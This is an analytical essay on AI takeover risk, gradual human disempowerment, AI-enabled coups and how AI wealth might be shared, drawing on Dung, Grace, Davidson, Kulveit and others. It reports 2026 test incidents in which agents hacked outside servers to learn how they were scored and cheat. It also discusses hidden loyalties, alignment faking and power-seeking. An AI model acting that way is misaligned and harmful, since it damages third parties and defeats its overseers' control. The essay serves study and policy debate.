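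Every builder would have to align its system. If ten companies and governments each had an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 60 per cent. Dung considers it possible but relatively unlikely that the aligned systems would restrain the others, since the first builder would have to be responsible and its system would have to be strong enough to stop everyone else's.

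The fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system trying to make as many paperclips as possible will make more if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A system has a goal in the relevant sense if it selects actions because they promote some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Dung concedes that human motives are messier than this and that an AI system's might be too, in which case nobody could safely infer that it would seize power. But he argues that current training methods seem more likely to produce single-minded optimisers.

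"Capable" in this argument means that the system would succeed if it tried, which makes the fifth premise very secure. The first premise is harder to defend, because it requires that greater intelligence would defeat any response from people and the AI systems still on their side.

Dung invites readers to assign their own probability to each premise. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so readers can multiply them without treating the premises as independent. Someone who gives each of the first four premises a 70 per cent chance, and accepts the fifth, gets 24 per cent. If they lower the third to 30 per cent because they think alignment will probably be solved, the result falls to about 10 per cent. Dung regards any such figure as a minimum, because somebody might also release a dangerous system on purpose.

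### Yudkowsky and Soares, and the call for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are far more certain. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article describes their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the most extreme version of the warning. Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that superintelligence built "with our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. The book's title omits the condition about current methods and understanding.

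Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that training selects for behaviour without determining the motives behind it. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet people enjoy artificial sweeteners, which contain almost no energy. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something only loosely related to helping. It would not need to hate people to harm them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "you are made out of atoms" which the AI can use for something else.

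The sweetener example shows that the motives training produces can differ from the training target, but not that the difference would be deadly. Engineers can also inspect their results and correct them along the way, which had no equivalent in evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that corrections that work on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to resist them, and that nobody will get a second attempt. Much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If they do, developers can learn from small failures, and Dung agrees that humanity's odds would then be better.

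The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory. Others include fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Somebody who thinks disaster unlikely could still sign the statement, since it only requires them to believe that nobody has yet shown the project to be safe. It also lists disempowerment and economic obsolescence among its concerns, so signing it does not necessarily mean agreeing with MIRI about extinction.

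### If machines gain power, do people lose it?

Most of this debate concerns whether AI systems would seize power, and people often assume that humans would lose theirs as a result. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) examines this assumption by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is the capacity to act, which one person can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains this second kind of power, and so do her patients. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to acquire power to do things, which doesn't directly imply that they would dominate people.

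Bales then tries to fill the gap by distinguishing three harms people might suffer. Domination means being subject to illegitimate power. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives, which resembles absolute disempowerment. Disenfranchisement means humanity has little say in where civilisation goes, even if people live well.

AI systems might dominate people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. But the systems would have to be strong enough to take control and still weak enough to need human workers or fear human resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it may not exist. Even for systems in this range, trade might work better than force, because people would probably fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and a system that could hire people cheaply would have little reason to risk a war.

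People could also lose out simply because AI systems took the land, energy and materials people need. This could happen without a Goldilocks zone, since a system with nothing to fear from people could still use up what they live on. But it does depend on what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large areas and which modest success would not satisfy. A trading system that seeks as much money as possible, forever, has such a goal, while one that advises on a single trade within the next minute does not. Bales also describes a case in which people keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then have no say over nearly everything that happens, though he leaves open whether that should count as disempowerment.

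He answers that radical disempowerment would be fairly likely if AI systems were vastly more capable than people and pursued unbounded goals, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. He considers the matter unsettled. The companies' stated goal bears only on the first condition, capability. A system could outperform people at every task while each task remained limited in scope, so building one would not by itself produce unbounded goals. Commercial demand for agents that work alone for weeks does push towards longer-term goals, but goals that span a few weeks are still far from unbounded.

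### Gaps in the argument

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists many places where she thinks the usual argument is incomplete. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about these risks, so she does not dismiss the subject.

One gap concerns goals, because Grace thinks a system could work usefully towards an aim, such as making Walmart profitable, without seizing every opportunity to advance it. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and they may prefer the same in machines. She also imagined a future in which most customers wanted systems that turn one thing into another, such as text into pictures. That now looks less likely, since the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes businesses using agents to contact suppliers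 and negotiate contracts. Her broader point still holds, because an agent could negotiate contracts without seeking control of the world.

Grace also questions how precise alignment has to be, since people manage to live together despite having different values. Machine learning can already produce convincing human faces that rarely lack basic features such as a nose, and she suggests it might learn human values about as well. Dung answers that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A system could write excellent papers on ethics without having any motive to follow them. Grace acknowledges a related exception, in which a system pretends during training to have the desired values. Her comparison with faces doesn't address this case, because generating faces doesn't involve a motive to deceive.

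Grace is more persuasive about power. Humans dominate other animals largely because they share knowledge and coordinate, and a genius alone in the Stone Age would have struggled to fetch water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A single machine somewhat cleverer than a person therefore should not be able to conquer the world. Dung would reply that there will be millions of copies sharing what they learn, which would be more like a society than a person, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Her objection makes a sudden takeover by one system less plausible, but it is weaker against a takeover by many.

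Finally, Grace rewrites the argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse, leak documents or resign. Grace anticipates this reply and says that the argument about AI should then state such conditions openly. That demand is fair, and critics can meet it, since a company run by AI would no longer have those people in it.

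Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but that she cannot see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely. Her conclusion conflicts more with Yudkowsky and Soares than with someone who puts the odds at one in ten.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects much more of this view. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reproduces a list of expert estimates of the risk that puts him at zero, Hinton at 50 per cent and Yudkowsky above 95. According to TVW, LeCun argues that fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown and that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will stand between people and all their information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, fears both takeover and centralized control. He told followers in September that companies cannot control their systems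 now, and that if they learned to, a tiny handful of people would hold unprecedented power.

LeCun and Dung therefore point towards opposite remedies. Spreading AI among many developers prevents any one of them from dominating if control is easy, but if control is hard, each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong.

### The test incidents and warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to The New Indian Express. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an outside investigation of the OpenAI case by METR and Redwood Research found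 that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat.

This is good evidence for part of Dung's third premise. The agents pursued a score in ways their developers had not wanted, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. The same behavior gives weaker support to the fourth premise, since the agents sought access that would help them but showed no sign of aiming to control people. People had also switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests.

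The incidents do not show that control will fail permanently. OpenAI's researchers did not know about the attack while it was happening, but people later discovered it, investigated and paused some training, so they could still step in. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, found early signs of some relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". This evidence offers only limited reassurance, because a capable system with bad intentions would have reason to wait until it could win. A better guide would be whether failures become rarer as systems improve. Company executives say that stronger models usually follow instructions better, though Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when they don't.

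On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure they are under, not fake. His warning is therefore as much about incentives as about technology.

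Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

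Critics suspect hype, since frightening claims might raise a company's valuation or bring regulation that favours the largest firms. That is hard to believe of Coxon, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. But a sincere estimate can still be wrong, and outsiders cannot check how Hubinger arrived at his. His admission about the missing plan is better evidence than his percentage, because solving alignment is his job and he knows what Anthropic has tried. The admission supports the claim that the problem is unsolved, but it does not show whether the problem will stay unsolved.

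### What AI researchers expect

The latest AI Impacts survey, which offers a wider range of opinion, asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes this wording from an earlier round. For the latest round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent and an average of 18.3 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 per cent in the round a year earlier. AI Impacts combined the answers of 1,489 people to three versions of the question. Of these people, 51 per cent gave odds of at least one in ten and 26 per cent gave at least one in four.

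AI Impacts published these results in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the summer's incidents. It invited authors from six leading conferences and journals, and only about 10 per cent responded. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less in those conferences and journals.

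The respondents also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of them put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, sponsored his post. The median of 10 per cent falls between very different views, and few respondents could support their number with a measured frequency.

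People often misreport what the figure refers to. Scher described it to TVW as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. The general question also leaves open how the disaster would happen, so a researcher who expects people to lose their influence gradually, with every machine obeying its owner, could give the same answer as one who expects machines to revolt.

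The 2022 survey asked separately about an inability to control advanced AI. Nolan reports a typical answer of 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for the general question. But a catastrophe caused by losing control is only one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds together. The change of wording moved the typical answer by five percentage points, as much as the rise between the last two rounds.

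## The view that power would pass to a few people

If machines replaced workers, soldiers and officials but kept following orders, some people would still own them and give those orders. Tom Davidson argues that these people would gain the power everyone else lost, so the companies' goal implies disempowerment for most people but not for all. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he writes that the most convincing versions of their story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power.

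### Why the owners might stay in charge

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose economic influence when they stop earning wages. Davidson agrees about the wages but points out that the income has to go to someone. If AI systems are property and earn nothing, all of it goes to the owners of capital (the machines, buildings and companies that produce things). If AI systems do earn wages, their makers can copy them quickly, and competition among the copies should push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned much more than that, governments could tax over half of their income and give the money to people.

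One commenter objected that the second step would also imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs too. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting lead. Davidson answered that AI wages probably wouldn't be exactly at the limit but might come close. His point about ownership is stronger. Competition gives an investor a reason to stop supervising her AI system, but no reason to let it keep the money it earns.

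Davidson makes a similar argument about government. Only a few companies and countries, chiefly the United States and China, lead in AI. He doubts that the dozens of people who control them would compete so fiercely that they all lost power. If developers had solved alignment, each leader could ask a truthful and superhumanly capable AI adviser where things were heading. In a single encounter, each rival may gain by handing more decisions to machines whatever the other does, even though both would be better off holding back. But the leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the other for doing this, and cooperation could survive. If cooperation failed, he suggests, the leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, and later control whatever the delegates had won.

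Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even with technical alignment solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no absolute figures, but if extreme power concentration had a 20 per cent chance, everyone losing power would have about a 2 per cent chance, which is small but not negligible for something permanent. His guess also rests on only a couple of days' thought, so it is better evidence of his own view than of the actual odds.

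Davidson would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand the problem better once it starts and will have AI to help them, but a coup or an AI takeover may become visible only when it is too late. This reasoning is less comforting for people outside the small group of owners and leaders, because the people best placed to respond would be the ones gaining from the change.

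### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case he could for the opposing view. His first version assumes AI that doesn't seek power but is only partly aligned. About twenty leading companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. The systems that give their users the biggest advantage also put some of their effort into their own goals. People who use them get ahead, and then find reasons to approve of the arrangement. Some decide that they have no right to judge a machine that wants to make paperclips. Others stop caring about anything twenty years away, or come to believe that machines ought to succeed humanity. Sceptics start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that devote more than 99 per cent of their output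 to their own goals.

The leaders fail to stop this because there are hundreds of them, they don't expect to die, and they believe they are losing nothing of value. Agreements are also hard to verify. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to check that the other AI will keep a promise, but no government wants to open its systems to an unverified foreign AI.

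Davidson finds this story coherent but unlikely. Cultures often change radically when an older generation dies, and he doesn't expect that to happen here. A commenter on the essay points out that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and fall out of touch. Davidson also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long. Over the years the story takes, millions of AI researchers could work on alignment, and they would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work. If they were sabotaging it, people would face the takeover risk that Dung describes.

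The second version assumes that developers know how to make AI fully aligned and truthful. They choose not to sell it, because honest systems embarrass the company and customers prefer flattery. Governments want flattering systems too. Eventually even the people at the top have no honest adviser to warn them. A few truth-seekers could build loyal AI successors and keep their wealth, but they would hold less than 1 per cent of the total and would lose any vote on how to use the rest.

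Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected. He remains doubtful because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and the companies' employees have good reasons to want honest systems. But the scenario exposes a gap in his case for the leaders. Solving alignment would make truthful advisers possible, but his case also requires the leaders to choose them and listen to them.

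### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, first author of "Gradual Disempowerment", begins his reply to Davidson's essay with the meaning of "aligned". He thinks everyone could lose power to AI that is aligned in the sense of doing what its developer wants and handling conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that alignment would prevent this only if the word means something much more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection.

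Kulveit then rejects the idea that a few dozen people control states and large corporations, arguing that the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king now has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Kulveit expects government AI systems to serve institutions in the same way. If the American government's systems were loyal to the state, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they were loyal to the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

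Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. An official could change the goals alone only if the system allowed one person to do so, and that would make the dictatorship easier to establish. Davidson also asked why a system loyal to the state would not protect its people, as the state's formal goals require.

Another commenter disputed the royal example. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully after seeing what happened to kings who resisted. On this reading, the decline of monarchy looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual drift.

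A second author of the paper argued that leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system do as it pleased with his domain afterwards. Each ruler who took such a deal would put pressure on the others, who need power now to have any later. Leaders who cooperated would also have to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

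Kulveit and Davidson both think most people could lose their influence, but they disagree about whether the last few hundred people who still had it would lose it too.

### Does owning the machines mean controlling them?

Kulveit also doubts that people would keep most of the wealth. His reply relies on an earlier essay about what happens to capital owners when an economy changes quickly. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. The new wealth came from factories, canals and railways, and the share of wealth held by people who had invested in land shrank. Today's owners could likewise turn out to hold the wrong assets.

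It is hard to spread investments across the whole economy, though doing so would seem to solve this. An index fund buys established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Some of these need little outside money, and others accept it only from a few large investors. Even in companies that people own, the managers know more than the shareholders and can keep some of the gains. If the managers were AI systems with interests of their own, they could build up capital and reinvest it.

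Small losses would then compound. If people lose a fraction *l* of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they keep (1 − *l*)ⁿ of it after *n* rounds. At 1 per cent a round, half is gone after 69 rounds, and at 5 per cent, after 14. Any steady rate of loss, however small, would eventually leave them with almost no share, but the formula doesn't show that such losses will occur. It also assumes that people regain none of what they lose, for example through taxes on the new owners. And people could still grow richer while their share shrank, so they might live very comfortably despite their relative disempowerment.

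Duvenaud made the same comparison in his interview with Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth. As far as he understands, they even ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

One weakness of the comparison is that the aristocrats were competing with people who wanted to get rich themselves. If every industrialist and factory hand had worked loyally for the landowners, the landowners would have kept their share. Aligned AI systems are supposed to be loyal in this way. The history therefore supports Duvenaud only if AI systems, or the people who run them, have interests that conflict with the owners'. If the conflict is with the people who run them, the history supports Davidson better, because power would pass from one small group to another. Matthew Barnett, who later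 co-founded Mechanize, commented on Kulveit and colleagues' paper that few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. That is partly because other people gained from it. Whether AI systems' gains would also matter morally is a separate question.

Ordinary shareholders are a more encouraging example. A retired teacher with an index fund owns a small part of several chipmakers and receives dividends without understanding their products. Davidson expects people to have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capital firms invest for clients today, and he thinks this would fail only if the systems were seriously misaligned. His critics would have to explain why people would then need to understand a business to profit from it, when they don't now.

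Part of their explanation is that the teacher relies on auditors, courts and fraud laws, and on a state that enforces them. Kulveit argues that people would depend on the state even more if they lived on property or taxes alone. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a person who can still work can survive losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The state may be no more likely than it is now to take people's property or fail to protect it, but the damage would be worse if it did.

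The teacher also has almost no say in what the chipmakers do, because her fund usually votes on her behalf. Her example is good evidence that ownership can protect people's living standards, but it provides little evidence about whether they would still direct the economy.

Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not collect a small rent forever. He fears they would be like useless heads of state in an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, which they neither run nor understand. Others might come to see it as selfish for a handful of people to occupy an acre of land when the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. He also thinks the most likely outcome is that people will be partway through gradual disempowerment when they fail at alignment, or that a faster AI takeover will come first. That brings him closer to Davidson,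 who suspects that misalignment explains much of the loss in stories where everyone loses.

### A deliberate seizure of power

Power could also become concentrated because someone deliberately takes it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to try, and think even established democracies would be at risk.

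Rulers currently need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can leak plans or delay them. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove this check.

The first is open loyalty to one leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI systems obey him, and during a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had decided how the systems should respond to illegal orders. Designers would also struggle to build a system that refuses to carry out a coup but doesn't refuse so readily that a legitimate commander can't use it.

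Second, an AI company's chief executive could have systems built that appear to serve their users but are secretly loyal to him. If AI systems were already doing most of the research, few employees would be able to notice, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. Governments that later bought the technology might miss the hidden loyalty even if they tested carefully.

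The third is exclusive access. A company or government might keep its most capable systems for a few senior people, perhaps for sound security reasons. Those people would then have far better strategic advice, weapons research and hacking ability than anyone who might oppose them. Their access could also help them create or conceal the two kinds of loyalty.

Someone planning a coup would want obedient AI systems, because misaligned ones might help and then take power for themselves. Solving the misalignment problem that worries Dung could therefore increase the danger of a coup, unless society also settled whom the systems should obey.

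Forethought's report is about systems much more capable than those of 2025. Researchers had already trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. The evidence that development was concentrated in a few companies was stronger. By April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. But three competitors can still watch one another, and the danger would be greater if one pulled far ahead or a government merged them.

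Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to forbid their systems from assisting coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to their capabilities. They want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can command enough military AI to take over. They believe these measures could make the risk very low if work starts early, though they concede that a powerful leader might dismantle some of them first.

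A coup could leave a much smaller group in charge than a gradual loss of influence would. Once in power, the leader could replace even close allies with AI systems and rule alone. If people instead lost influence gradually because their labour stopped being valuable, everyone with substantial property might keep some influence. The size of that group would depend on how widely people own capital.

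### How concentrated ownership is

In the United States, ownership is already very uneven, and more so for shares than for other wealth. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give these figures for shares in listed companies in 2023:

| US households, by wealth | Share of household-owned stock |
|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

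The average household in the top group therefore owned about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no stock. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Ownership of young AI companies is narrower still, because most have belonged to founders, early employees and private investors. Trammell and Patel noted in December 2025 that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI but an American saving through an ordinary workplace pension could not. Small investors could invest in some AI companies indirectly, for instance by buying shares in Microsoft, which owned part of OpenAI. A stock-market listing would let more people invest, but often after a company's fastest growth. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

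Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, argue that AI would make this inequality matter much more. They start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose.

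Suppose 100 machines earn $10 each, or $1,000 in total, and their owners double the number. If the machines need workers, each might then earn only $4, and the total would fall to $800. If they don't need workers, the extra machines stay useful, so each might still earn $9, and the total would rise to $1,800. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to have this second effect, which would eventually send nearly all income to the owners of capital.

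The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. For the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75, well above the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually their homes. A cheap house isn't used to produce chips or robots, so its owner would gain little from automation. For share ownership, the coefficient is probably well above 0.9.

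Differences in returns would widen the gap over time. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one at 10 per cent a year and the other at 8, the first will be 2.5 times as rich after 50 years and more than six times as rich after a century. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machinery with underused labour.

In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht complained that the argument mixes the replacement of workers with separate questions about returns, taxes and international coordination. Full automation could make capital the source of almost all income without making the rich ever richer relative to everyone else. For the gap to keep growing, some people must also keep saving more or earning higher returns than others, and AI could make returns more equal by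 giving small investors better advice. But share ownership is already so concentrated that the shift to capital income alone would leave most people with very little of the income.

### Proposals to spread ownership

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a high, progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They think countries would have to coordinate it, since owners can build their next factory elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and she then invests only in the other. At a return of 5 per cent, it would take almost a decade for her to have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax. If returns reached 100 per cent, it would take less than a year. The country that attracted the most capital might also soon grow too powerful for the others to punish.

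In January 2026 they added a simpler option, a flat consumption tax whose revenue the government would divide equally among everyone. In their simplest model, this would not discourage saving. But it would redistribute income without changing who owns the capital, so people could live well on the payments while a few owners still decided what to build.

Other proposals aim to spread ownership itself. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest small savers' deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing companies to list their shares. They also cite a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge leading AI efforts into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. That would let far more people buy shares, but it would help people with no savings only if somebody gave them shares. It would also leave fewer independent AI developers,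 and Davidson and his co-authors regard having more of them as a protection against coups.

Davidson outlines a plan that would reach people without savings. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without yearly redistribution.

A public wealth fund would instead hold the investments collectively and pay everyone a dividend. Alaska has paid one since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, although in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half. Individual accounts would be harder to cut quietly, but people could be tempted or pressured to sell them, which is why Davidson would restrict withdrawals. In the extreme case, a fund could own all capital. Trammell and Patel note that this need not mean central planning, because AI-run firms could still compete under state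 ownership. However, whoever controlled the state would also control every company.

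## The view that better machines would give people more power

AI companies more often promise to give everyone machines to use than a share of the income from owning them. The view behind this promise is that people gain influence from AI that outperforms them, as a farmer gains from a tractor that ploughs faster than she can dig.

The fullest version is Meta's essay of August 2026, in which Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, predicts a future where "everyone has a greater role in shaping the world than today". Altman (2025) made a similar case in *The Gentle Singularity*, as did Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), though with more doubts. Their case combines three claims, and each depends on different conditions:

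1. Cheap expertise widens what each person can do.
2. Abundance makes people less dependent on employers.
3. If everyone has access to powerful AI, nobody can use it to dominate everyone else.

### Cheap expertise

Zuckerberg expects everyone to have an agent that works around the clock on their health, career and finances, and a tutor with a PhD in every subject. People with an idea for a business could build it without raising money or hiring a large team. He writes that his eight-year-old daughter already makes videos in an evening that would once have taken him months. Altman suggested in February 2025 that within a decade everyone on Earth might be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today.

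Medicine shows why this view is attractive. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of very hard published cases, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent at best. This is Microsoft's own result, and written cases are tidier than real ones. But someone far from a specialist could gain a lot from such a system without anyone else losing power.

People would gain influence over shared decisions less easily, because their opponents would have the same tools. A resident who objects to a new road could send the council an expert report. So could the road's supporters, and the construction company could afford a better one. The resident could do more than before but might not win more often.

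The claim also requires people to keep contributing something. Altman thinks they will contribute ideas, and he expects good times for "the idea guys", who need somebody else to build what they think of. That makes sense while AI is better at building than at inventing. But Zuckerberg expects invention to be superintelligence's main contribution, and a system that outperforms people at everything would also have better ideas about what to build. People would then contribute mainly their wishes. Wishes can direct production, as customers' wishes direct what a bakery makes, but only if the people who have them also have money.

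### Abundance

Altman says the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, AI work that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. He expects the cost of intelligence to end up close to the cost of electricity. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but thinks a world getting rich so quickly could consider policies it could never afford before. Zuckerberg expects employment to grow over time, with more companies and fewer people in each. In either case, someone who can live cheaply or start a business can leave a bad employer.

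For better machines to give people more power, the things people live on must become cheap, not only intelligence. Free legal advice from an AI, for example, would not create more land to build on. People also need a secure claim on what the machines produce, and the companies' leaders are vague about how people would get one. In 2024 Amodei suspected that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He also imagined an economy of AI systems that would give people resources based on the systems' judgement of what to reward, which would ultimately come from human values. He warned that all such solutions had many possible problems and that people would probably have to fight for a good one.

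People in that economy might be rich and have no boss, but their income would depend on how the systems judged them. Amodei's 2026 essay raises a milder idea with a similar problem, that companies might keep paying employees long after those employees stop producing economic value. Employees can bargain by threatening to leave when a company needs their work, but not when it pays them out of generosity. Abundance could therefore free people from employers but leave them dependent on whoever pays them instead.

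### Access for everyone

Zuckerberg illustrates the claim about access with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, she would have an unfair advantage in court even when she was wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business.

The example works only if the lawyers are about equally good. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to sell extra computing power through an auction, which it says will give everyone the lowest possible price. But in an auction, scarce computing power goes to whoever can pay the most, so a tenant with the free version might face a landlord whose lawyer uses a thousand times as much.

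Zuckerberg would give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets them, because he argues that those who defend society against criminals must always have more resources. This may be sensible, but it leaves citizens weaker than their government. Amodei fears that rival powers could each repress their own people, who would have no powerful AI for defence. In 2024 he had described a more hopeful possibility, in which everyone carries an AI version, which no dictator can block, of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Even then he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance.

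Equal access also has to help defenders as much as attackers. Two equally good lawyers can cancel each other out because a judge decides between them, but someone releasing an engineered virus needs to succeed only once. Zuckerberg would control dangerous materials more tightly and speed up the approval of new treatments. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that this plan does not explain how to handle a disaster that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes.

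Zuckerberg himself raises the most serious difficulty. An AI system that improved itself might in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, so a system using a small share of the world's computing power could be more capable than everyone else's combined. He therefore wants companies to devote the significant majority of computing power to people's own goals, but by his own figure a majority would probably not be enough. If people directed 90 units of computing power and a self-improving system used the other 10 a hundred times as efficiently, that system would have the equivalent of 1,000 units. The plan could still work if the improvements quickly reached everyone's agents. Several self-improving systems might also check one another, but Zuckerberg doubts that people could rely on such systems to be benevolent.

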